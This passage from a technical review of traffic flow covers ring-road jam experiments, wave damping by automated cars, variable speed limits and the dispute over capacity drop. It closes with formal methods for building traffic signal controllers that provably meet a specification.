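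Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the density of cars on a 314-metre ring inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Over two days in December 2009, 52 students took turns driving identical small cars in 19 sessions, with 10 to 40 cars on the track. A laser scanner at the centre recorded each car's position about five times a second.

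With 25 cars or fewer, traffic stayed smooth. With 28 to 34 cars on the second day, jams formed, and the clearest of them again moved backwards at about 20 km/h. Tadaki and colleagues therefore put the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. Traffic on Japanese motorways becomes unstable at about 25 cars per kilometre, but free traffic there moves at 120 km/h, compared with 40 km/h on the ring. Since a car going three times as fast needs about three times the headway, they consider the two figures consistent.

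That threshold is uncertain. With 28 and 30 cars, the measurements included both free and jammed flow at the same density, which suggests that smooth traffic at those densities can persist for a while and then break down into a jam. Only one session on the second day had 25 cars, and it ran for about ten minutes, barely longer than the 2008 jam took to form.

Stability also depended on how people drove. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds didn't vary more as the track filled up, even with 30, 35 and 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left those sessions out of the main analysis and kept only that day's warm-ups. That is reasonable for studying normal driving, but the excluded sessions show that traffic with the same cars on the same track can be stable or unstable at the same density, depending on how people choose to drive, so a certifier can't treat the critical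 density as a property of the road.

### A line of 25 cars

On a ring, a disturbance eventually comes back to the car that started it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using a straight line of 25 cars on a 3.2 km stretch of suburban road in Hefei, China, in January 2013. The lead car held a constant speed, using cruise control at higher speeds, and the others followed normally without overtaking. Satellite receivers recorded every car's position to within a metre, ten times a second.

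The further back a car was in the line, the more its speed varied. In most runs, the speeds of cars near the rear varied by over 20 km/h. When the leader drove at about 7 km/h, the rear cars occasionally had to stop. This happened with no bottleneck and with the leader driving at an almost steady speed, which is strong evidence against the view that every wave has an external cause.

The standard deviation of speed grew along the platoon in an unexpected way. When the leader was slow, it rose almost linearly. At higher speeds, it followed a concave curve, rising steeply over the first few cars and then more gently. Jiang and colleagues simulated the same runs with the optimal velocity model, a version of it that adds the speed difference, the IDM and one other model. All four gave convex curves, in which the growth gets faster towards the back.

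A convex curve is what string instability should produce. If each car multiplies the swing by 1.033, it doubles about every 21 cars. Random variation accumulates differently. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) considers drivers who simply copy the speed of the car ahead, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the standard deviation for the nth follower is

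$$\sigma_n = \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

If each driver adds an error of 1 km/h, the accumulated error is 2 km/h at the fourth follower, 5 km/h at the twenty-fifth and 10 km/h at the hundredth. This growth is concave, and it occurs without any driver amplifying the errors of those ahead.

The gaps in the Hefei data support the same conclusion. One driver followed about 15 metres behind the car ahead at a steady 25 km/h for nearly three minutes, then let the gap grow to over 30 metres with hardly any change in speed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers either don't care about spacing within some range or keep changing the spacing they prefer. When the researchers made the preferred time gap in the IDM jump at random between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, about once every seven seconds, the simulated curve became concave and closely matched the measurements. Similar changes to the other three models corrected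 the curve's shape but not its size.

The four original models already included small random accelerations, so noise alone isn't enough. The noise has to last for several seconds, which agrees with the persistent errors that Zhou and colleagues found when they calibrated drivers individually. The result is limited, though, because Jiang and colleagues tried only one set of parameters for each standard model, and because any curve must bend eventually, since cars can't go slower than zero.

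The two explanations lead to different guarantees. If waves come from instability, a controller could prevent them by keeping traffic below a threshold. If they come from accumulated noise, there may be no such threshold, and a verifier could at best bound the probability that a wave of a given size appears within a given number of cars.

### One automated car on a ring

A driver can weaken a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead instead of speeding up and slowing down with it. The gap in front grows when the cars ahead speed up and shrinks when they slow down, so the driver barely has to brake.

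Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. They told the other drivers to behave as in rush hour and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in all three experiments, at ordinary flows of about 1,800 vehicles an hour. The special car then changed its way of driving. In experiment A it held a set speed unless the gap became too short. In B a trained human driver did the same by hand. In C the car worked out the target from its own recent speeds. The table compares traffic when the waves first appeared with the best controlled period:

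| | A: set speed | B: trained driver | C: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres/100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (per vehicle-km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Flow (vehicles/h) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The stability formula helps explain how one car in 21 can have such a large effect. A car at constant speed passes on none of the oscillation ahead of it, so any disturbance behind it has to start growing anew. At 3.3% growth per car, a disturbance less than doubles over the next 20 cars.

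The effect depended on choosing the right speed, which an outside observer supplied in experiments A and B. In experiment A the wave almost disappeared at a set speed of 7.5 m/s. When the researchers raised it to 8.0 m/s, an increase of less than 2 km/h, the car kept catching up with the one in front and having to slow down, and the wave came back. The wave also returned when the controller was off.

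The gains in flow are harder to attribute to the controller. In experiment A, flow was highest, at 2,133 vehicles an hour, after the researchers switched the controller off. In experiment C, flow was 2,160 vehicles an hour before the first strong wave and did not return to that level while the controller was on. The reductions in braking and fuel use are large and appear in all three experiments, but the researchers ran each design only once.

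Ordinary drivers can learn a similar style. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), drivers who took a course used less fuel on a closed circuit, with no significant change in average speed. They also left longer gaps, so the group took up more road. At the same speed, longer gaps mean a lower flow, which may be a problem on a busy motorway.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

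In November 2022, researchers tested the idea in open traffic in the MegaVanderTest, which put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The project behind the test aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analyses one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 with its standard cruise-control sensors and a new controller. The controller calculates three accelerations and applies the lowest. The first keeps the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible, the second brings the car's speed towards a target, and the third is based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead will do next. The target comes from a central server that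 estimates traffic further ahead or, if that estimate is unavailable, from the average speed of the vehicle ahead over roughly one wave period.

Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres, which is about 43 cars at the 14-metre spacing of the example queue. By comparison, the best result on the ring was a 96% fall in variance. The motorway had four lanes, so other drivers could move into any gap the car left.

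This is encouraging for a single car in open traffic, but the comparison is weak. It covers only one morning and assumes that the traffic behind the car would otherwise have behaved like the traffic ahead. Ji and colleagues found that waves on this road merge and split as they travel, so some of the difference could have arisen anyway. The comparison also doesn't measure the fleet's combined effect. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, mention the data from the 100 cars but still describe the effect of automated vehicles on traffic as poorly understood, because so few are on the road.

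The test also showed how a proof can fail in practice. Hayat and colleagues' safety rule provably prevents the car from hitting its leader if it starts at a safe distance and nobody cuts in dangerously. The proof assumes that the car measures the gap correctly, but the front sensor lost the leader several times during the experiment, for example because of a bend, a slope or a radar fault. The controller could then greatly overestimate the gap, so the design needed extra rules for a lost signal.

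### SPECIALIST on the Dutch A12

Lower speed limits can shrink a wave without any special cars. SPECIALIST, a Dutch algorithm, uses shock-wave theory to calculate when and where to impose them.

The example triangle shows how this can work. Suppose a lane has a band of stopped traffic at 120 vehicles per kilometre. Cars leave its front at 2,000 an hour, so the front moves backwards at 20 km/h. If cars also arrive at the tail at 2,000 an hour, the tail moves at the same speed and the band keeps its length. When the signs upstream lower the speed limit from 100 to 60 km/h, the cars there slow down together, so their density stays at 20 per kilometre and their flow falls to 1,200 an hour. The tail then moves backwards at only 1,200/(120 − 20) = 12 km/h. The front catches up with it at 8 km/h, so a 500-metre band disappears in under four minutes.

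During that time the tail meets 4.5 km of slowed traffic, so the lower limit has to cover at least that much road. If drivers slow only to 80 km/h, the band lasts seven and a half minutes and the limit has to cover 12 km. Whether the method works on a given road can therefore depend on how well drivers comply.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, report that SPECIALIST ran on 14 km of the A12 and resolved nearly 80% of waves when it was active. This is among the best field evidence that the kinematic wave model can guide a controller. However, the figure covers only the waves for which the algorithm switched on. Some of those might have faded anyway, so the share that SPECIALIST removed could be lower.

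### Is commercial cruise control string stable?

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. If it amplifies disturbances, every driver who switches it on makes stop-and-go waves more likely.

Zhao and Yu fitted the optimal velocity model to human drivers on an 800-metre ring and to cars using adaptive cruise control in real traffic. The parameter β, which measures how strongly a driver or automated car responds to speed differences, was above 1 per second for most of the human drivers and below 1 for most of the automated cars. Some automated cars also left a gap of 15 to 20 metres at a standstill, while most people left less than 5. Individual cars differed so much that Zhao and Yu advise against treating automated and human drivers as two uniform classes.

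Any driver with a 1.5-second time gap and a β above 0.67 is string stable under the formula V′ < α/2 + β. Most of the human drivers would pass at that gap, yet people driving on ring roads still produce waves. The formula leaves out reaction delays and random changes in driver behavior, so passing is weak evidence of stability, though failing is more informative. Some automated cars might fail because of the lower values of β.

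Direct tests suggest that many adaptive cruise control systems are string unstable. Gunter and colleagues, whose work Zhao and Yu cite, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year and reported in 2020 that all seven had this problem. Newer systems may be better. The MegaVanderTest car also used standard sensors, so the weakness probably lies more in the software than in the hardware.

### What a guarantee can cover

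It is not realistic to specify that no stop-and-go wave will ever form, because smooth and jammed traffic can occur at the same density. The threshold for jams also changes with drivers' mood, and random variation can build up even behind a lead car that holds a constant speed.

A wave that already exists is much easier to predict. Waves travelled at about 20 km/h on the two Japanese rings and on Japanese motorways. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* treats this speed and the outflow from a jam as measured quantities that modellers can calibrate against. Given the measurements on other roads, a cautious verifier might allow for any speed from 10 to 24 km/h.

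A specification can therefore require a response once a wave is detected. Suppose a detector finds a wave 3 km downstream of a speed-limit sign. If the wave survives, it will reach the sign in 7.5 to 18 minutes, so a rule that the limit must drop within five minutes of detection ensures that the sign changes first. If the wave fades on the way, drivers will have slowed down unnecessarily.

Detector spacing limits this guarantee. If detectors are 1 km apart, a wave that starts just upstream of one must travel almost a kilometre to reach the next, which takes nearly six minutes at 10 km/h. Drivers who meet the wave before it gets there receive no warning.

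## Traffic breakdown and capacity drop

Congestion on real motorways nearly always starts at a bottleneck, although stop-and-go waves can form without one on a ring road. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) cites a study of about 400 traffic jams on the German A5 that found no jam without a bottleneck. Engineers call the change from free to congested traffic at a bottleneck a breakdown. It doesn't happen at a fixed flow, so a controller can't rule out a queue by keeping traffic just below some limit. Once a queue has formed, the bottleneck usually passes fewer vehicles than before, which makes the queue slow to clear.

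### Breakdown as a random event

Motorway traffic can flow freely at 6,000 vehicles an hour one day and break down at 5,500 the next, perhaps because a driver braked for a merging lorry. Kerner's *Three-Phase Traffic Theory and Highway Capacity* cites measurements showing that the probability of breakdown rises with flow.

The German engineer Werner Brilon and co-authors describe this with a Weibull distribution, which is also a common model for the strength of materials. The probability that a flow q causes a breakdown within a short interval, such as five minutes, is

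$$F(q) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{q}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The scale β is the flow at which this probability reaches 63%, and the shape α determines how steeply the probability rises. An interval that ends in a breakdown gives one observation of capacity, while an interval without a breakdown shows only that capacity was higher than the flow. The fitting method has to use both kinds.

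Suppose the capacity of a three-lane motorway follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 13 and a scale of 7,000 vehicles an hour. The chance of breakdown in a five-minute interval is then about 13% at a flow of 6,000 vehicles an hour and about 3% at 5,400. If the intervals are independent, the chance over an hour is about 80% at the higher flow and 34% at the lower one. A ramp meter that cuts the flow by 10% would therefore prevent many breakdowns, but about one hour in three would still have one. To reduce the hourly chance to 1%, the meter would have to hold the flow to about 4,060 vehicles an hour. That figure depends on the part of the distribution where engineers observe the fewest breakdowns.

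Assuming independence is cautious. If the road's capacity were instead random but fixed for the whole hour, because of the weather for example, the chance of breakdown at 6,000 vehicles an hour would stay at 13%. The true value probably lies between 13% and 80%.

### Measurements of the capacity drop

*Capacity Drop on Freeways* (Yuan, 2016) defines the queue discharge rate as the flow measured downstream of a jam. The capacity drop is the difference between this rate and the highest flow the road carried before the queue formed, usually expressed as a percentage.

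Anupriya and colleagues compiled measurements from earlier research, including these:

| Site | Bottleneck | Capacity drop |
|---|---|---|
| I-8, San Diego | Merge | −0.4% to 1.1% |
| Queen Elizabeth Way, Toronto | Merge | −7.8% to 10.4% |
| US-169, Minneapolis (2004) | Merge | 2% to 5% |
| US-169, Minneapolis (2013) | Merge | 8% to 15% |
| M4, London | Merge | 6.7% to 10.7% |
| Gardiner Expressway, Toronto | Merge and curve | 3% to 12% |
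| I-805, San Diego | Merge | 5% to 18% |
| M6, United Kingdom | Merge | 25% |

A negative value means that flow rose after the queue formed. Some of the variation probably reflects differences between roads, but even the two sets of results from US-169 don't overlap. The researchers also used different methods. Some looked for a fall in minute-by-minute flows, while others compared cumulative counts upstream and downstream.

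### The dispute over whether the drop exists

Most engineering measurements of the capacity drop cover only a few days. In 2020 the economists Anderson and Davis used several hundred days of data from three Californian bottlenecks where the motorway loses lanes. According to Anupriya and colleagues, Anderson and Davis averaged the flow before and after the queue formed over all the days and found no drop. Their conclusion applies to ordinary queues, without crashes, lane closures or bad weather.

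Averaging over many days avoids mistaking random variation for a capacity drop. Suppose the flow through a bottleneck averages 6,000 vehicles an hour both before and after the queue forms, and five-minute readings vary around this with a standard deviation of 3%. The highest of twelve readings will typically be about 6,290. A researcher who treats that reading as the capacity will report a false drop of nearly 5%. Breakdown is also more likely when the flow is high, so even the last reading before the queue tends to be above average.

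This may have inflated some of the larger estimates. In *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop*, Jin, Gan and Lebacque (2013) report a drop of about 16% at a merge on Interstate 405 in Irvine, California. Using data from a single day, they compared a maximum flow of 9,500 vehicles an hour in free traffic with a typical flow of about 8,000 in congestion.

Averaging can also hide a real drop if the researcher gets the queue's starting time wrong. Anderson and Davis counted a queue as formed when the speed at the nearest upstream detector fell to 30 mph (48 km/h), but Anupriya and colleagues object that this threshold may not identify the right moment. If the flow falls from 6,000 to 5,400 and the detector registers the queue ten minutes late, ten of the fifteen minutes labelled "before" have the lower flow. The average for those fifteen minutes is then 5,600, so the drop appears to be less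 than 4% instead of 10%.

The size of this error depends on the bottleneck. On the example triangle, queued traffic flowing at 5,400 vehicles an hour across three lanes moves at 60 km/h, so a 30 mph (48 km/h) threshold would not detect the queue. But if four lanes narrow to two that can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour, the queue upstream moves at about 14 km/h, and a detector would register it soon after it arrived. The objection is therefore weaker for the lane drops that Anderson and Davis studied than for merges.

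Anupriya and colleagues avoided choosing a starting time by reading the drop from their fitted curves of flow against occupancy. Their instrumental-variable method, which corrects for hidden influences such as weather, changed the results considerably:

| Site | Drop without the correction | Drop with the correction | Anderson and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 24 | 27.4% | 7.8% | None |
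| State Route 91 | 14.0% | None | Not studied |
| State Route 12 | 11.5% | 10.9% | None |

"None" means no statistically significant drop. At all three sites, the corrected curve peaked at an occupancy of about 17%.

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about Routes 24 and 12, and neither result settles the matter. The curve for Route 24 gives an implausibly high capacity for the tunnel, and a curve pooled over months doesn't compare flows before and after a particular queue. A certifier can still make the safer assumption that capacity drops. If that assumption is wrong, the model will overestimate clearance times, but leaving out a real drop may invalidate a proof that the queue clears on time.

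### Possible causes

Most explanations involve gaps that open in front of vehicles as they leave the queue. One cause may be vehicles' limited acceleration after changing lanes. A driver who moves at 10 m/s into a lane where traffic is travelling at 20 m/s, and accelerates at 1 m/s², takes ten seconds to match the other cars' speed. In that time, the car ahead gets 50 metres further away. On the example triangle, a car takes up 38 metres of road at 20 m/s, so the lane has lost room for more than one vehicle.

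Drivers may also leave longer headways after being in a queue. In the example triangle, increasing the time gap from 1.5 to 1.7 seconds, a change drivers would find hard to notice, reduces a lane's capacity by 10%, from 2,000 to 1,800 vehicles an hour.

Another possibility is that the flow before the queue was too high to last. Drivers briefly accept short headways when somebody merges in front of them, then fall back to a normal distance. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and Coifman that attributes the drop to this return to normal. If Kim and Coifman are right, the lower flow is the road's real capacity, and a world model should use it even before a queue forms.

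Lane changes can't be the only cause, because researchers have also found capacity drops on roads with a single lane.

### Sags on Japanese expressways

Kai, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation of capacity drop that doesn't depend on lane changes (*Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop*). They studied sags, where a road starts to climb or its descent becomes less steep and drivers often slow down without noticing.

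In the model, the time gap τ that drivers leave grows gradually along the sag. The capacity of a lane at position x is

$$C(x) = \frac{u\kappa}{1 + u\kappa\,\tau(x)}$$

where u is the free speed and κ is the jam density. At the Semimaru sag, the average time gap rose from 1.56 to 2.03 seconds over about 800 metres, which reduced the estimated capacity from 1,940 to 1,552 vehicles an hour per lane. Beyond the sag, drivers accelerate only gently. The outflow settles at the rate for which the following rule and the acceleration limit give the same acceleration at the end of the sag. Slower acceleration therefore means a larger drop.

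Kai and colleagues fitted this model to speeds from vehicles' toll units and flows from loop detectors, using ten traffic jams at each of four sags. They chose the time gaps to reproduce the speeds within the sag, so a good fit there is little evidence for the model. A better test compares the estimated capacity with the flow in the 15 minutes before breakdown, which they had not used for fitting. The last column below uses that measured flow as the starting point for the drop. Flows are in vehicles an hour per lane:

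| Sag | Estimated capacity | Flow before breakdown | Flow out of the queue | Drop from estimated capacity | Drop from measured flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nisshin | 1,740 | 1,705 | 1,540 | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Semimaru | 1,552 | 1,535 | 1,398 | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Takasaka | 1,351 | 1,573 | 1,274 | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Komagawa | 1,446 | 1,513 | 1,308 | 9.5% | 13.5% |

The estimated capacity is within 5% of the earlier flow at three sags, which supports the model well. The model fails at Takasaka, where the estimated drop is the smallest of the four but the measured one is the largest. Kai and colleagues suggest that drivers heading for a nearby service area crowd into the left lane and slow it down, which reduces the outflow further. In the model, that reduction appears as a lower capacity.

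The theory also covers tunnels, but Kai and colleagues tested it only at sags. They chose jams that had clearly started at the sag, so the results don't show how well the model works for a queue with several causes.

If slow acceleration causes the drop, encouraging drivers to speed up should reduce it. Japanese expressways already use illuminated signs and loudspeakers to tell drivers where the queue ends, with some success.

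### Hesitant drivers in Nanjing

Han and colleagues used drones to track individual vehicles on two busy motorway sections in Nanjing where traffic joined and left within a few hundred metres. They call a driver "hesitant" on a given occasion if the driver accelerates later than Newell's car-following model predicts. The same driver may respond normally the next time.

If traffic speeds up from v₀ to the free speed v_f, a delay of τ seconds opens an extra gap of (v_f − v₀)τ. With a fraction α of drivers hesitating, the outflow per lane is

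$$Q = \frac{v_f}{s_c + \alpha\,E[g]}$$

where s_c is the spacing at capacity and E[g] is the average extra gap per hesitant driver. Suppose the free speed is 20 m/s, the spacing at capacity is 36 metres, and a third of drivers hesitate for one second on average. If they accelerate from 10 m/s, the flow falls from 2,000 to about 1,830 vehicles an hour. If they start from a standstill, it falls to about 1,690. Slower queues should therefore have larger drops.

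Some gaps close before they reduce the outflow. If another driver hesitates further down the road, the traffic ahead of the gap slows and the driver behind it catches up. This can happen often at a fixed bottleneck, where drivers hesitate at different points over several hundred metres. It happens less in a moving jam, because drivers leave it one after another, each a little further upstream than the last. Han and colleagues use this difference to explain why observers have measured lower outflows from moving jams than from queues at fixed bottlenecks.

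Their full formula, which allows for these closing gaps, had an average error of 2.1% over 12 five-minute intervals at the first site and 1.5% over five intervals at the second. This is better than guessing each site's average flow, which would have given errors of about 3.4% and 3.0%, but the flows didn't vary much. Han and colleagues also estimated the number and length of the hesitations from the same intervals whose flow they calculated, so the results show that gaps can account for the drop once it has happened, but not that a controller could predict it.

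### The crash example with a capacity drop

Jin and colleagues add a capacity drop to the kinematic wave model by changing the rule for flow through the bottleneck. If the traffic arriving can all get through, it does. Otherwise the flow is limited to

$$C_* = C\,(1 - \Delta)$$

where C is the normal capacity and Δ is the size of the drop. They prove that the model still has a unique solution for a sudden jump in density at the bottleneck. However, Δ is an input that engineers have to measure at each site. The model also makes the drop happen instantly at a single point, whereas on real roads it develops after a queue has built up and affects a kilometre or two.

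With this rule, the same average density can produce different flows. Jin and colleagues simulated 112 vehicles on a ring road with four lanes on one half and three on the other. After a small disturbance, the flow averaged about 6,170 vehicles an hour, but after a larger one, a queue formed and the flow settled at about 5,950.

The rule also changes the result of the earlier example, in which a crash limited the flow on a three-lane road to 3,000 vehicles an hour for half an hour, while demand was 4,500. The backlog of 750 vehicles then took 30 minutes to clear at the full capacity of 6,000 an hour. With a 10% capacity drop, the road discharges only 5,400 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by 900 an hour and takes 50 minutes to clear. The total delay rises from 375 to 500 vehicle-hours.

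Larger drops have a disproportionate effect:

| Capacity drop | Time to clear after the crash | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 minutes | 375 |
| 5% | 38 minutes | 422 |
| 10% | 50 minutes | 500 |
| 15% | 75 minutes | 656 |
| 20% | 150 minutes | 1,125 |
| 25% | Never | No limit |

The published measurements cover this whole range, so a site's own measured drop is much more useful for a proof with a deadline than a typical value from the literature.

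The outcome is even more sensitive to the capacity drop when demand is high. If 5,400 vehicles an hour arrive, the same crash leaves a queue of 1,200 vehicles by the time the crew clears it. Without a drop, the queue then shrinks by 600 vehicles an hour and is gone in two hours. With a 10% drop, vehicles leave as fast as they arrive, so the queue never clears. If demand were 5,300 an hour with the same drop, the queue would take eleven and a half hours to clear. In practice the queue would last until the end of the rush hour, so a proof that it eventually clears also needs an assumption about when demand falls.

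A controller needs different limits for preventing a queue and for removing one. In the Weibull example, holding the flow at 5,400 makes a breakdown much less likely. If a breakdown happens anyway and capacity drops by 10%, the controller must reduce the flow below 5,400 to shrink the queue.

The queue takes 50 minutes to clear wherever its front is, but the front's position affects how far the queue extends. If the front stays at the crash site, the queue extends 8.3 km upstream, as before. The traffic behind the front speeds up to 60 km/h, and this faster queue then shrinks back towards the site. If the front moves upstream instead, it travels at about 15 km/h and catches the tail 11.1 km from the crash. The queue would therefore block a junction 10 km upstream only if the front moves.

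### Kerner's three-phase theory

In the late 1990s, the German physicist Boris Kerner developed a theory, mainly from data on the A5, that divides traffic into three phases: free flow, synchronized flow and wide moving jams. Kerner distinguishes the two congested phases by the behaviour of their downstream front, where drivers start to accelerate. In a wide moving jam, this front moves upstream at a constant average speed, even through other bottlenecks. All other congestion is synchronized flow. Its downstream front usually stays at the bottleneck, and speeds tend to become similar across the lanes.

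In this theory, breakdown is a sudden change from free flow to synchronized flow. Wide moving jams usually form later, inside the synchronized flow and further upstream. Traffic just upstream of the bottleneck becomes compressed, which Kerner calls the pinch effect. Small jams appear in this compressed traffic, and some of them grow as they travel.

Kerner's more radical hypothesis is that synchronized flow has no fundamental diagram, because its steady states can cover an area of the flow-density graph instead of a single curve. This is consistent with the Hefei experiment, in which one driver's gap grew from 15 to 30 metres at a nearly constant 25 km/h. If everyone drove 5-metre cars this way, the flow at that speed could range from about 710 to 1,250 vehicles an hour.

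Kerner argues that the curves engineers fit to detector data are averages over complicated patterns of congestion, so they don't show that a curve for steady traffic exists. He has argued elsewhere that classical models can't support reliable traffic control because they misrepresent breakdown. In a kinematic wave model with a fixed capacity of 6,000, a flow of 5,900 is perfectly safe. In Kerner's theory, free traffic can persist at that flow, but a large enough disturbance will make it break down, and the controller's own actions might cause such a disturbance.

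### The reply from Treiber, Kesting and Helbing

Treiber and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different uses of the word "phase". They also tested whether conventional models could reproduce the patterns that Kerner thought they could not produce. They simulated a motorway with an on-ramp, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and a macroscopic model, both of which have a fundamental diagram. With suitable parameters, both models reproduced the pinch effect and a spreading region of smooth synchronized flow.

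Treiber and colleagues also simulated a car-following model by Kerner and Klenov, which uses 19 rules to update a vehicle's speed. One of its parameters sets how wide a range of time gaps drivers will accept. When they reduced that range to a single value, which gave the model an ordinary fundamental diagram, the main patterns still appeared. This is strong evidence that Kerner's two-dimensional area isn't needed to explain them.

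Some patterns from the Kerner–Klenov model didn't appear in the motorway data. In one pattern, waves inside the congestion moved at a different speed from the congestion's downstream front, sometimes at over 40 km/h. In the data, the front either stayed at the bottleneck or moved upstream at a characteristic speed of about 15 to 20 km/h, and it could switch from one to the other when a crew cleared a crash. The longer reach of 11.1 km is therefore a realistic possibility in the crash example.

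The reply is less convincing as a defence of any particular model's predictions, because Treiber and colleagues chose parameters that would produce the disputed patterns and compared the results by general appearance. They say the next step is to calibrate competing models and test them statistically on new data.

Kerner's criticism is fair when applied to a kinematic wave model with a fixed capacity and no capacity drop, but it is too broad for classical theory as a whole, because conventional car-following models can also produce free traffic that breaks down only after a large disturbance. The Dutch SPECIALIST algorithm shows that simple wave theory can support at least one kind of control.

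However, the traffic patterns in the simulations depended on the IDM's maximum acceleration, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a controller with the model. With the other parameters fixed, values between 0.93 and 1.3 m/s² produced the patterns that Kerner describes. The smooth synchronized flow disappeared below 0.93 m/s², and the stop-and-go waves disappeared above 1.3 m/s². The two calibrations described earlier gave values of 1.06 and 1.32 m/s², which fall on opposite sides of the upper limit, although those calibrations also differed in their other parameters. A verifier that used only the higher value could approve a controller without testing it against a stop-and-go wave.

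## Proofs about traffic controllers and what they assume

Researchers have proved that some traffic controllers meet formal specifications. Most of the proofs model a road network as a set of queues, without parameters for individual drivers. Each proof applies to a real road only as far as its model's assumptions hold there.

### Building a signal controller from its specification

In formal synthesis, a computer takes a model and a specification and either constructs a controller that satisfies the specification or fails to find one. *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow* (Coogan, Arcak and Belta, 2016) describes such a method for road networks.

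Their network consists of one-way roads, called links, that meet at junctions. Its state is the number of vehicles on each link. As in the cell transmission model, each link has a demand D (what it can send in one time step) and a supply S (what it can accept). Demand rises with the number of vehicles on the link, and supply falls. When link ℓ has a green light, the number of vehicles that leave it is

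$$f_\ell = \min\left\{ D_\ell(x_\ell),\; \min_k \frac{\alpha_{\ell k}}{\beta_{\ell k}}\, S_k(x_k) \right\}$$

Here x is the number of vehicles on a link, and k stands for each link that drivers can enter from ℓ. The turn ratio β is the share of departing vehicles that enter k, and α is the share of k's supply open to traffic from ℓ. No vehicles leave a link while its light is red. A link's next vehicle count is its current count, minus departures, plus arrivals from other links and from outside the network.

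The inner minimum means that one full exit holds up every driver on the link. If half of them want to turn into a street with room for three more cars, only six can leave, even if the street the others want is empty.

A network has infinitely many possible states, so the method divides them into a finite number of boxes. A box gives a range for every link, such as 10 to 20 vehicles on one and 30 to 40 on another. For each box and each signal setting, the computer lists the boxes the network could be in one step later. The list must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that can't. A controller that works for every transition on the list also works in the original model. However, if the list includes too many impossible transitions, the computer may find no controller even though one exists.

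### Mixed monotonicity

To build the list, the computer needs limits on the next state from anywhere in a box. Trying every starting point is impossible, but traffic has a structure that makes two calculations enough. In an earlier paper, *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Coogan and colleagues prove that each link's count always affects another link's next count in the same direction:

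| More vehicles on | Next count on link ℓ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Link ℓ itself | Same or higher | They are already there |
| A link that feeds ℓ | Same or higher | More vehicles are ready to enter |
| A link that ℓ feeds | Same or higher | Vehicles can't get out of ℓ |
| Another exit from the junction that feeds ℓ | Same or lower | Its queue blocks drivers heading for ℓ |

Without the last row, the system would be monotone, meaning that more vehicles now never lead to fewer later. Because one effect runs the other way, the system is called mixed monotone. Formally, if F(x) is the next state, there is a function g(x, y) that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals F(x) when both arguments are x. For any state x between a lower corner a and an upper corner b of a box,

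$$g(a, b) \le F(x) \le g(b, a)$$

The left inequality holds because neither replacing a with x nor replacing b with x can lower g. The right inequality follows in the same way. Arrivals from outside take their lowest permitted values on the left and their highest on the right.

The proof for the first row of the table requires time steps too short for a link to go from blocking traffic to being empty within one step. Otherwise, a higher count now could lead to a lower count at the next step.

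### A three-link example

Coogan and colleagues illustrate the method with a junction without signals, where traffic from link 1 divides evenly between links 2 and 3. Each link can hold 50 vehicles.

| Link | Vehicles now | Most that can leave per step | Arrivals from outside | Vehicles one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 to 30 |
| 2 | 15 to 30 | 5 | 5 to 8 | 20 to 43 |
| 3 | 30 to 45 | 30 | 0 to 5 | 10 to 25 |

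The upper limit for link 2 comes from the highest count on link 2 and the lowest on link 3. When link 3 holds 30 vehicles, it has room for 20 more, so link 1 releases its full 20 and 10 of them enter link 2. Five vehicles leave link 2 and up to eight arrive from outside, so the upper limit is 30 + 10 − 5 + 8 = 43.

The lower limit uses the opposite corner. With 45 vehicles on link 3, there is room for only five more, so link 1 can release only ten, five of which enter link 2. This gives a lower limit of 15 + 5 − 5 + 5 = 20.

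The resulting box is slightly too large, because it contains a state that can't occur, with 20 vehicles on link 2 and 10 on link 3. Link 2 can end with 20 only if link 3 began with 45, and link 3 would then still have at least 20. Coogan and colleagues accept such errors because the calculation takes so little compute. An exact calculation is possible when the demand and supply curves consist of straight lines, but the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of links.

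### A game against the traffic

The computer then treats control as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, the environment. At each step the controller chooses the signals, and the environment chooses the next box from the list. The controller wins if the specification holds whatever the environment does.

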